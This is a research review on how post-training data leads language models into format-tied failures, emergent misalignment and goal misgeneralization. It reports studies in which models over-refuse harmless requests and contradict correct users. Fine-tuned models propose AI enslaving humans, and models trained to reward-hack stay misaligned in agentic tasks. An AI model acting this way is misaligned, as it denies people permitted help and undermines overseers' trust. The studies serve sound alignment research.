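Claude Haiku 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, answered "No" to the question "Is 5+8=13?" and then gave 13 as the correct sum. The model could add the two numbers, since it did so later in the same response. But a language model writes one token at a time, so it produced the "No" before it wrote the sum, and evidently without using it.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Haiku about another sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The share of responses that rejected the sum depended heavily on the wording:

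| Question | Share answered "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is 2+5=7? Answer only yes or no. | 95% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the differences. The researchers found no clear pattern of syntax or formatting that separates rejected wordings from accepted ones. Haiku's responses also varied with the numbers. It rejected most small sums but tended to accept those with two equal numbers and some in which one was twice the other.

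These tests covered only Haiku's responses, so they cannot show what the model's internal activity encoded when it answered "No". *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared internal representations with answers in six open models, before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In every model, linear probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements contained negations. Several models still answered poorly before post-training, which then corrected their answers. Probes also did well at distinguishing human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but on that task post-training made the models' answers worse on average. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the models turned what they represented into an answer.

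### Searching for misplaced behavior

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behavior, such as writing code or correcting a user's false assumption. If the prompts in one dataset share an incidental feature, a model may learn to produce the behavior whenever that feature appears. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training, after the separate chunks of data.

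SURF is a search tool for finding such failures. A search starts with a description of one kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large stock of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The target model answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts are more likely to be used in the next round.

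The searches turned up odd responses. GPT-5.1 answered a short text about what to do in different kinds of weather with a Python program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request whose function names mentioned vouchers and invoices, calling it dangerous and probably illegal. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle about a donkey.

For each model and kind of failure, the researchers kept 75 prompts and counted how many produced the failure:

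| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Contradicting a correct user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
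| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

Each search concentrates on the prompts that work best, so these figures do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. A figure of 100 percent means only that the search ended with 75 successful prompts. A low figure may mean that the models handle mathematics reliably or that the search was worse at finding failures there.

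Most of the failures were repeatable. When the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version, the failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wordings. Adding the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which describe the intended behavior in detail, made the failures much rarer but did not eliminate them.

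Newer models have appeared, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested. No one seems to have published a repeat of the arithmetic test on them.

### Tracing the failures in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a chat model that the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 released all of the model's training data, including about 940,000 fine-tuning examples, so Murray and colleagues could look for the source of its failures.

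Their second tool, TURF, starts from a faulty response and works backward. A language model first describes every training prompt and every training response in ten short phrases. The tool then picks the phrase that best captures what is wrong with the faulty response, such as "provides extensive code examples", and retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses. Finally, it finds which features of the prompt that led to the faulty response are most common among the training prompts paired with those responses.

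Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary questions with code when they were phrased in elaborate language. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The count is not adjusted for how common formal vocabulary is in the rest of the data, but a word search supports the link. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

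Mathematical notation had a similar effect. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and 65 percent of its responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting formulas, appears in 23 percent of its prompts, compared with 0.07 percent in the other mathematics datasets. Almost all mathematics prompts with LaTeX therefore come from this dataset, and its share would exceed 98 percent even if the others combined were five times its size.

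Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it writes a sympy program it may also invent the program's output. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to a set of mathematics problems without changing their meaning. The model's use of sympy rose by 50 percent, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. The effect persisted after a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

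The layout of a question could also shorten the model's reasoning. Some of Tülu 3's training data consists of prompts to extract information from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and an instruction to answer in one word. The researchers applied this layout to 1,500 logic questions but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 percent shorter on average, often only a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, gave answers of about the same length and accuracy in both layouts, so the new layout did not make the questions harder in general. But Qwen2-7B also started from a different pretrained model, so this comparison alone does not prove that the fine-tuning data caused the drop.

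In the fourth case, the model had the relevant knowledge but rejected true statements. Tülu 3's training data includes about 11,000 prompts that train it to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent. For example, one asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says that he didn't. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had the same form. Those 250 prompts make up less than 0.03% of the fine-tuning examples.

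Other small groups of examples had similar effects. Roughly 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity sometimes led it to claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models. A few refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13 led it to refuse all kinds of harmless questions about that phone.

### Removing or balancing the examples

The evidence from TURF is correlational, so Murray and colleagues also trained new models on altered data. They varied the number of examples in which false claims about inventors are rejected and the number in which questions about true ones are answered correctly. Removing the rejections or adding correct answers made the models reject fewer true claims. Removing the rest of the dataset used to teach the model to push back also reduced these mistaken rejections, so examples in other formats had contributed to them.

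A short calculation shows why correct answers to true claims should help. Suppose that a model responds only to the form of the question, and consider the loss on its choice between rejecting the claim and answering. The best such a model can do is to reject claims as often as the training examples do:

| True claims added to 250 false ones | Best rejection rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
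| 25 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 250 | 50% | 0.69 |

A model could bring the loss close to zero in every row by using its stored information about inventors. Without true claims, the format rule does just as well, so training does not favor using that information. The added true claims are disambiguating examples because the format rule does worse on them.

The experiments suggest that the models used this knowledge. The models still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims in every run, even when they rejected fewer true ones. If they had only become less inclined to reject questions of this form, they would also have accepted more false claims.

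When a behavior is unrelated to a prompt's meaning, a model can only learn how often it occurs with a given format. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows 93 percent of such prompts in its training data. Models trained without the phrase never used it. When models were trained on a mix of examples with and without the phrase, how often they used it depended on the mix.

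Later training did not reliably remove the format-tied behaviors that Tülu 3 learned in fine-tuning. The researchers compared versions of the model after fine-tuning, after training on preferences between pairs of responses, and after reinforcement learning. Some of the behaviors grew stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but they generally persisted. The 8-billion-parameter model showed them most consistently, but the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models had learned them too. The experiments with altered data did not include the full reinforcement learning stage, so they do not show how much of the improvement would last.

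The model rejected true claims mainly in response to short, isolated questions. It did so less often when any other exchange came before the question, even one in which the model rejected a claim. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned its response to the bare question, and that a longer prompt looks more like other parts of its training data.

### Whether the data or the learner is at fault

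Murray and colleagues mainly blame the data rather than how the model learned from it. Post-training examples show when a behavior should occur but rarely when it should stop. Nothing in the 250 rejections indicates whether the model should reject only false claims or all claims in that format.

The opposing view is that the fault lies with the learner. Llama 3.1 had presumably learned who invented the lightning rod during pretraining, and a person who read the same 250 examples would be very unlikely to conclude that nobody ever invented anything. Both rules fit the examples equally well, so something about the model or its training led it to respond to the format. The contests between text features support this view, since the classifiers tended to rely on surface features rather than features such as lying.

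The experiments with altered data show that the examples helped cause the fault and that changing them can correct it. They cannot settle the dispute, because the model and the training method stayed much the same. A test of the learner would keep the 250 examples unchanged, vary the pretrained model or the training method, and check whether the model still rejects true claims. The comparison of Tülu 3 at three sizes comes closest to such a test and suggests that a larger model reduces the problem only somewhat.

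In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created a similar fault on purpose. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each subject area its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94 percent of the facts correctly with the familiar pattern, but 40 percent with a pattern from another area. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93 percent of the time. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters had similar results. The models thus relied heavily on sentence patterns, but again nothing in the training data discouraged this, because pattern and subject area always went together.

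The training data can determine which surface cue improves a model's accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo-3-7B, before its post-training, begin its responses with a period, a paragraph break and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent. "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in the model's training data. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of this data and repeated that stage of training on a smaller scale. With "Chicken" as the first word, the new model solved 37.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data. The new model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food in other contexts.

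In both versions, the learner attached better reasoning to an arbitrary opening word. No built-in preference could explain why "chicken" should have this effect, and the experiment does not explain why the learner tied the behavior to an opening word. Reinforcement learning then used the association instead of removing it. It raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B would begin with the original cue from 0.14 to 0.65, which accounted for much of the model's gain in accuracy.

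Laubrock's experiments show how fine-tuning data and a model's existing representations can combine to affect its judgments. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the fine-tuning data made a model better at judging whether a human or an AI had written a newspaper article or a textbook summary. But it reversed the model's judgments on chat messages, so the model tended to take human messages for AI ones. A probe trained on the model's activity on news texts before fine-tuning made the same reversal, because the direction that separated human from AI writing in news pointed the opposite way in chat messages.

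Researchers have also tried changing the learner, although no change has worked everywhere. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from judgments of good and bad responses. Stronger spurious correlations often made the models worse, and the best method depended on the task and the kind of correlation. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find the unwanted feature without labels and keep fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it. The paper attributes such features to how people select the training data, but its remedy changes the learner.

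A remedy can also make a model follow a cue less often without teaching the model when to follow it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models to give the same answer to a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods they tried reduced the influence of wrong hints, but also reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. The hints came before the answer options in training, and the effect was usually much weaker when they came after the options.

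The goal of this training partly explains the result, because a model can achieve it by ignoring every hint. But when Gupta and colleagues made one method's target answers depend on whether the hint was right, the effect mostly became weaker rather than more selective. The task may be harder than the one about inventors. A model that can't answer a question without a hint has little basis for telling a good hint from a bad one, while Tülu 3 had probably already learned about Franklin and the lightning rod.

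### Attempts to correct newer models

Removing the offending examples does not always work as well as it did for Tülu 3. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments on Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes questioned whether the year was 2026 when it summarized recent documents. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts with responses written by a newer Gemini model, and it learned the same behavior. For 734 of the prompts, a response mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing their responses with ones from other companies' models removed the behavior.

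This favors adding examples of the right behavior over deleting examples of the wrong behavior. Without the date prompts, nothing in the data showed the model how to treat a recent date, and the remaining Gemini responses may have contained milder forms of the same habit. The researchers list several such explanations but could not identify which examples were responsible.

A fault can also be harder to isolate when the model has related behaviors. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, searched a public set of preference data for concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. They found examples that rewarded flattering answers to physics questions. Ordinary training on this data increased that behavior and three others tied to particular kinds of prompt. Their best intervention reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically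 reliable only for one, inventing web links. They suspect that flattery about physics is hard to separate from flattery in general, which the model had already learned.

Developers must notice a problem in their data before they can balance it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. They showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 of the datasets and asked them to predict the side effects. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time and a leading language model 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

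A behavior that developers reward in only one context can also appear in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. A reward meant to encourage that style tended to favor responses that mentioned these creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of those that mentioned goblins, so the habit was still strongly tied to it. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality prompt. OpenAI suspects the habit spread further when it reused the models' responses as fine-tuning data. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and learned the habit, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model.

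## Harmful training data and whether the learned behavior stays in its context

Most of the faults in Tülu 3 appeared only in response to particular kinds of prompt, but fine-tuning can also spread a behavior far beyond the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe models that were trained only to write insecure code but then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. In these studies, a misaligned answer is harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to human values.

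### Broad effects of a narrow task

The training set contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new programming tasks. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and used another model to grade the answers. About 20 percent were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some, the model proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous or illegal advice. The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

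Training on secure code for similar tasks did not have this effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it more compliant but not broadly malicious. Other models were trained on responses with the same insecure code, but the users had requested it for a legitimate reason such as teaching. These models were not broadly misaligned on the same questions either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the responses matters more than the code itself.

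The effect does not depend on post-training, since a pretrained model that had never been trained as an assistant also became misaligned. Stopping training early does not look like a promising remedy, because misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model became noticeable after about 40 training steps and then kept increasing along with the model's performance on the coding task.

### A persona already in the model

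In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. To explain it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many components that are easier to interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text, then looked for components that became more active after harmful fine-tuning.

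The researchers picked the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. Ten had an especially strong influence on misalignment. The most important one responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

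Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers, and a model that predicts it well has to represent their characters. Strengthening the representation of a malicious character makes insecure code or bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the harmful examples. But the same representation affects answers about politics or money. On this account, gradient descent favors an abstract representation because the model already has it and a small change can activate it.

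Two later studies support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant part of the model's activity before any misaligned model was trained, so it is not merely a by-product of harmful fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent, and the web documents that most activated these features were often stories about villains.

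Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, so the model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to imitate. It still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Training therefore seems to produce the general change easily. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct comparison by Soligo and colleagues, in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than a narrow one.

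### Mixing in harmless examples

In practice, harmful examples are usually a small part of a larger dataset. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied what happens when the rest of the data is harmless. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish.

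The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open questions, and its accuracy on a test of truthfulness did not fall. The researchers then asked versions of the same questions related to the sea. Three of these produced misaligned answers 1.4, 4.3 and 8.7 percent of the time. The highest rate came from a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, while the matching remark about a road trip produced no misaligned answers. The researchers call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data.

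The second experiment combined the insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat responses. The researchers tested the models on the open questions as they stood, and again with an instruction to format the answer like code:

| Model | Insecure code in training set | Misaligned, ordinary format | Misaligned, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
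| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With no harmless data in training, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was about 20 percent on ordinary questions and 65 percent on questions that evoked programming. Adding even a small share of harmless chat nearly eliminated misalignment in the ordinary format but was much less effective in the code-like format.

The misaligned answers were still broad in content, but a narrower set of prompts led to them. A question about gender roles could receive a hateful answer, although the training set contained nothing on the subject. The averages also leave out some irregular results. On certain questions, the rate of misaligned answers in the code-like format was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code, and this pattern held when the researchers trained additional models.

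### Why harmless data can tie the behavior to a context

One explanation is that harmless examples change which solution has the lowest loss. If every training example is harmful, a general shift toward harmful answers fits all of them. If the data also includes harmless examples from other contexts, a general shift raises the loss on those, while a shift that depends on the context fits both kinds. This is an inference from the results, since nobody has tracked the two solutions during training.

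A small calculation shows how it could work. Suppose that training can add a general shift b, which affects every prompt, and a gated shift g, which affects only prompts in the harmful context. Harmful examples call for a total shift of 1 and harmless ones for a shift of 0. Training also prefers small changes, and suppose that a gated shift costs three times as much as a general one of the same size. If p is the share of harmful examples, training minimizes

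p(1 − b − g)² + (1 − p)b² + 0.01(b² + 3g²)

The last term is the cost of changing the model. The solutions are:

| Share of harmful examples | General shift, b | Gated shift, g | Total shift in the harmful context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

With only harmful data, most of the change is general because a general change carries a smaller penalty. Replacing a tenth of the data with harmless examples makes most of the change specific to the harmful context, but hardly alters the total shift there. The penalties are invented, and a shift is not the same as a rate of misaligned answers, but the pattern resembles the results for insecure code.

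Betley and colleagues found that misalignment was stronger in code-like formats even without harmless data. When they trained models on number sequences written by a model with malicious instructions, misalignment was strongest on test questions with the same structure as the training prompts. Neither result should occur if contrast with harmless data were the only source of context dependence. In the first row of the calculation, where all the data is harmful, a quarter of the shift is still gated, because splitting the change between two components takes a smaller update than putting it all in one. Harmless data would then increase a dependence on context that already exists.

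The harmless examples also have to differ from the harmful ones in a way the model can use. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers within the same field, so the subject of a prompt did not indicate whether the answer would be correct. Misalignment on ordinary questions appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, or when 75 percent of the code was insecure. By contrast, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent chat, and it showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. The two studies graded answers differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

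### Behavior that appears only with contrast

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show that harmless examples can even bring out a behavior that hardly appears without them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and received a historical name for an American bird that is no longer in use. Afterward, the model answered 8.1 percent of Michael's general questions in the manner of the nineteenth century. When the researchers added 20,000 training examples in which other users received names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9 percent for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

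In the first dataset, the old-fashioned answers appeared with both the name Michael and the task of naming birds. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate the style mainly with the task, which takes up much more of the prompt and response than a single name does. General questions do not involve that task, so the style rarely appeared in answers to them. The added examples showed the same task without the style, which made the name the best predictor of the style. A difference in scale had a similar effect on the bird classifiers.

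The added examples have to resemble the original ones. Adding general instructions and answers had no effect in the bird experiment. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, adding ordinary images of the digits that had been mislabeled made the classifier depend on an incidental mark, but adding as many images of other digits did not.

The choice of optimizer also mattered. Most of these experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. When the researchers used plain gradient descent on small batches, Qwen3-8B still learned the nineteenth-century style, but the style no longer depended on the name. Clarke and colleagues' proposed regression model does not explain this result. Contrast in the data may therefore not be enough to tie a behavior to its context, even when the examples clearly separate the context from the task.

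### Breaking the link with the context

If conditional misalignment comes from a correlation between context and harmful answers, harmless examples that share the context should weaken it. Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in *ContextLift*. They fine-tuned the model on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice, plus 20 percent as many harmless examples. In some runs, they attached a sentence from the harmful dataset's prompts to half of the harmless examples. One of these examples began with a sentence about a possible security breach at the user's company, followed by an unrelated question and its original harmless answer.

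They then tested the model on broad questions preceded by a sentence about the user's situation in the same field. The rates of misaligned answers were:

| Harmless examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| General examples, half of them duplicates | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
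| Half with a sentence from the harmful dataset | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

On questions without the opening sentence, general examples alone already reduced the rates to between 1.9 and 5.6 percent, so a test on ordinary questions would have missed most of the difference between the last four rows.

These results are the most direct evidence for the contrast explanation, because every run that added examples added the same number. The model still gave bad advice more than 90 percent of the time when asked for advice in the harmful field, so it had evidently learned to respond to the request instead of the background. Most of the remaining misaligned answers responded to the opening sentence, giving bad advice on a problem the user had mentioned only in passing, which is close to what the model had been trained to do.

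The effect of the everyday sentences is harder to explain. None of them concerned security, law or medicine, yet they produced about three quarters of the improvement. Perhaps the model learned from them that a description of the user's situation should not determine how it answers. Sentences from the harmful dataset still helped more, so the topic matters too. The main results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the test covered only one kind of cue.

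*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a related problem, in which behavior appropriate in one field spreads to another where it is inappropriate. Examples of good behavior from the affected field reduced the problem substantially, but general examples did little to correct it.

### Traces in the model's activity

The contrast explanation predicts that uniform data leads to a general change, and that varied data replaces it with one that depends on context. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the first prediction. It compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their original versions. The average difference in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed what each model had been trained on. A language model given these measurements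 identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. Without them, it identified the subject for 39 percent, even though it could question the models ten times as often.

Minder and colleagues attribute the difference to a topic that all the training examples share. A model can lower its loss by always representing that topic, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they removed the constant difference from three models that had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models, while loss on ordinary text fell in two, so in those two the constant difference had helped on the training set but hurt on ordinary text.

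Adding unrelated text to the training set weakened the traces considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as fine-tuning data. With twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, little of the constant shift remained. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, but the other two lost much less, so they could apparently keep most of what they had learned without representing its topic in every context.

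This fits the view that nothing restrains a general change until other data penalizes it. But the mixing experiments used models with false facts, and the researchers did not test whether a context-dependent change had replaced the constant one, so the study supports only the first part of the explanation.

In training runs on harmful data alone, Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the harmful examples fell. They also varied the learning rate schedule, looking for a run with equally low loss but better behavior on other subjects. When they tested enough questions, the largest advantage was only about 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. Changing the schedule did not lead training to a narrow solution, if one exists.

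They then compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activity on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The changes had much in common. Directions that captured most of the change on training prompts could reconstruct the change on a typical test prompt with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match in direction). The more a test prompt's activity had overlapped with that of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar its change was to theirs.

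The last result suggests that generality is a matter of degree. A change learned on one set of prompts affects other prompts more when the model represents them more similarly, which could explain why code-like questions produced more misaligned answers even when the training data included no harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralize when the training examples are too similar to show where a behavior should stop. They did not train on mixtures of harmful and harmless data, so their results are consistent with the contrast explanation but do not test it.

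### Safety training after the harmful data

Developers can also train on harmless data afterward. Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o on secure code after training on insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5 percent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

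Dubiński and colleagues repeated this kind of repair with up to 10,000 harmless chat examples and again tested the code-like format. Misalignment nearly disappeared on ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times as high in the code-like format, at 0.41 percent. Most of the misaligned answers in that format came from two of the eight questions.

That is far below the 22.3 percent that remained when GPT-4o was trained on a mixture containing 20 percent insecure code. This is probably because the harmful examples in a mixture keep rewarding harmful behavior in their own context until training ends, whereas a later stage with only harmless data never rewards it. Some of the harmful behavior may still survive that later stage, because the gradient fades once the model answers chat questions well.

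The gap was larger in a more realistic setting. Dubiński and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) of models at Anthropic that had learned reward hacking, or earning rewards by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. These models also became misaligned in other ways. MacDiarmid's team then gave them safety training based on human preferences, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests but persisted in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions, such as in a programming environment. On some agentic tests, up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained.

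The contrast explanation would predict this result, because the safety data covered chat but largely omitted agentic work. The result does not establish that explanation, because chat and agentic tasks differ in more than their format. Safety training might have failed to carry over for other reasons, such as the greater length of agentic tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has begun to study the problem outside company systems. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) have released the code and trained models from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* so that others can examine them.

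### Explaining the harmful behavior during training

Inoculation prompting, the added training instruction that reduced reliance on ambiance in restaurant reviews, also reduces emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. The tests in those experiments left out the training instruction, so they could not show whether the instruction had become a cue for misaligned behavior.

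Dubiński and colleagues revisited the dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. As in the original study, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions after training on this data. But when the questions mentioned a similar educational purpose, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, trained on the same data, the figure was only 0.3 percent. In other experiments, harmless instructions that resembled the training instruction, or meant the opposite, could also bring the misaligned behavior back.

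Training a model on its own responses weakened the effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer incorrectly. When the test prompts included the same instruction, 21.6 percent of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

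Written reasoning also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4 percent in an earlier experiment to 3.1 percent when the training responses included reasoning that explained why the answer should be wrong. When that reasoning was removed from the same responses, the rate was 6.3 percent, so part of the improvement came from something else. Reinforcement learning at companies usually involves both a model's own responses and written reasoning, which may be why inoculation prompting worked better at Anthropic than in these smaller experiments.

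## Game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. An agent can learn a shortcut just as a classifier can, but the agent may then use everything it has learned about its environment to reach the wrong place.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

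### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated a different layout for each level, so the agent could not memorize one route and had to learn to jump and dodge.

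Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Running right had earned the full reward in every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to look for the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, perhaps often by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would accidentally hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the real coin more often than this estimate, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

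When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often, and a larger share reduced misses further. These levels are disambiguating examples, because running right and getting the coin require different actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20 percent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Varied layouts were enough for the agent to learn to move well, but it learned to pursue the coin only when the coin's position also varied.

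The agent consisted of an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, leaving the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

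### Incompetence and faulty rewards

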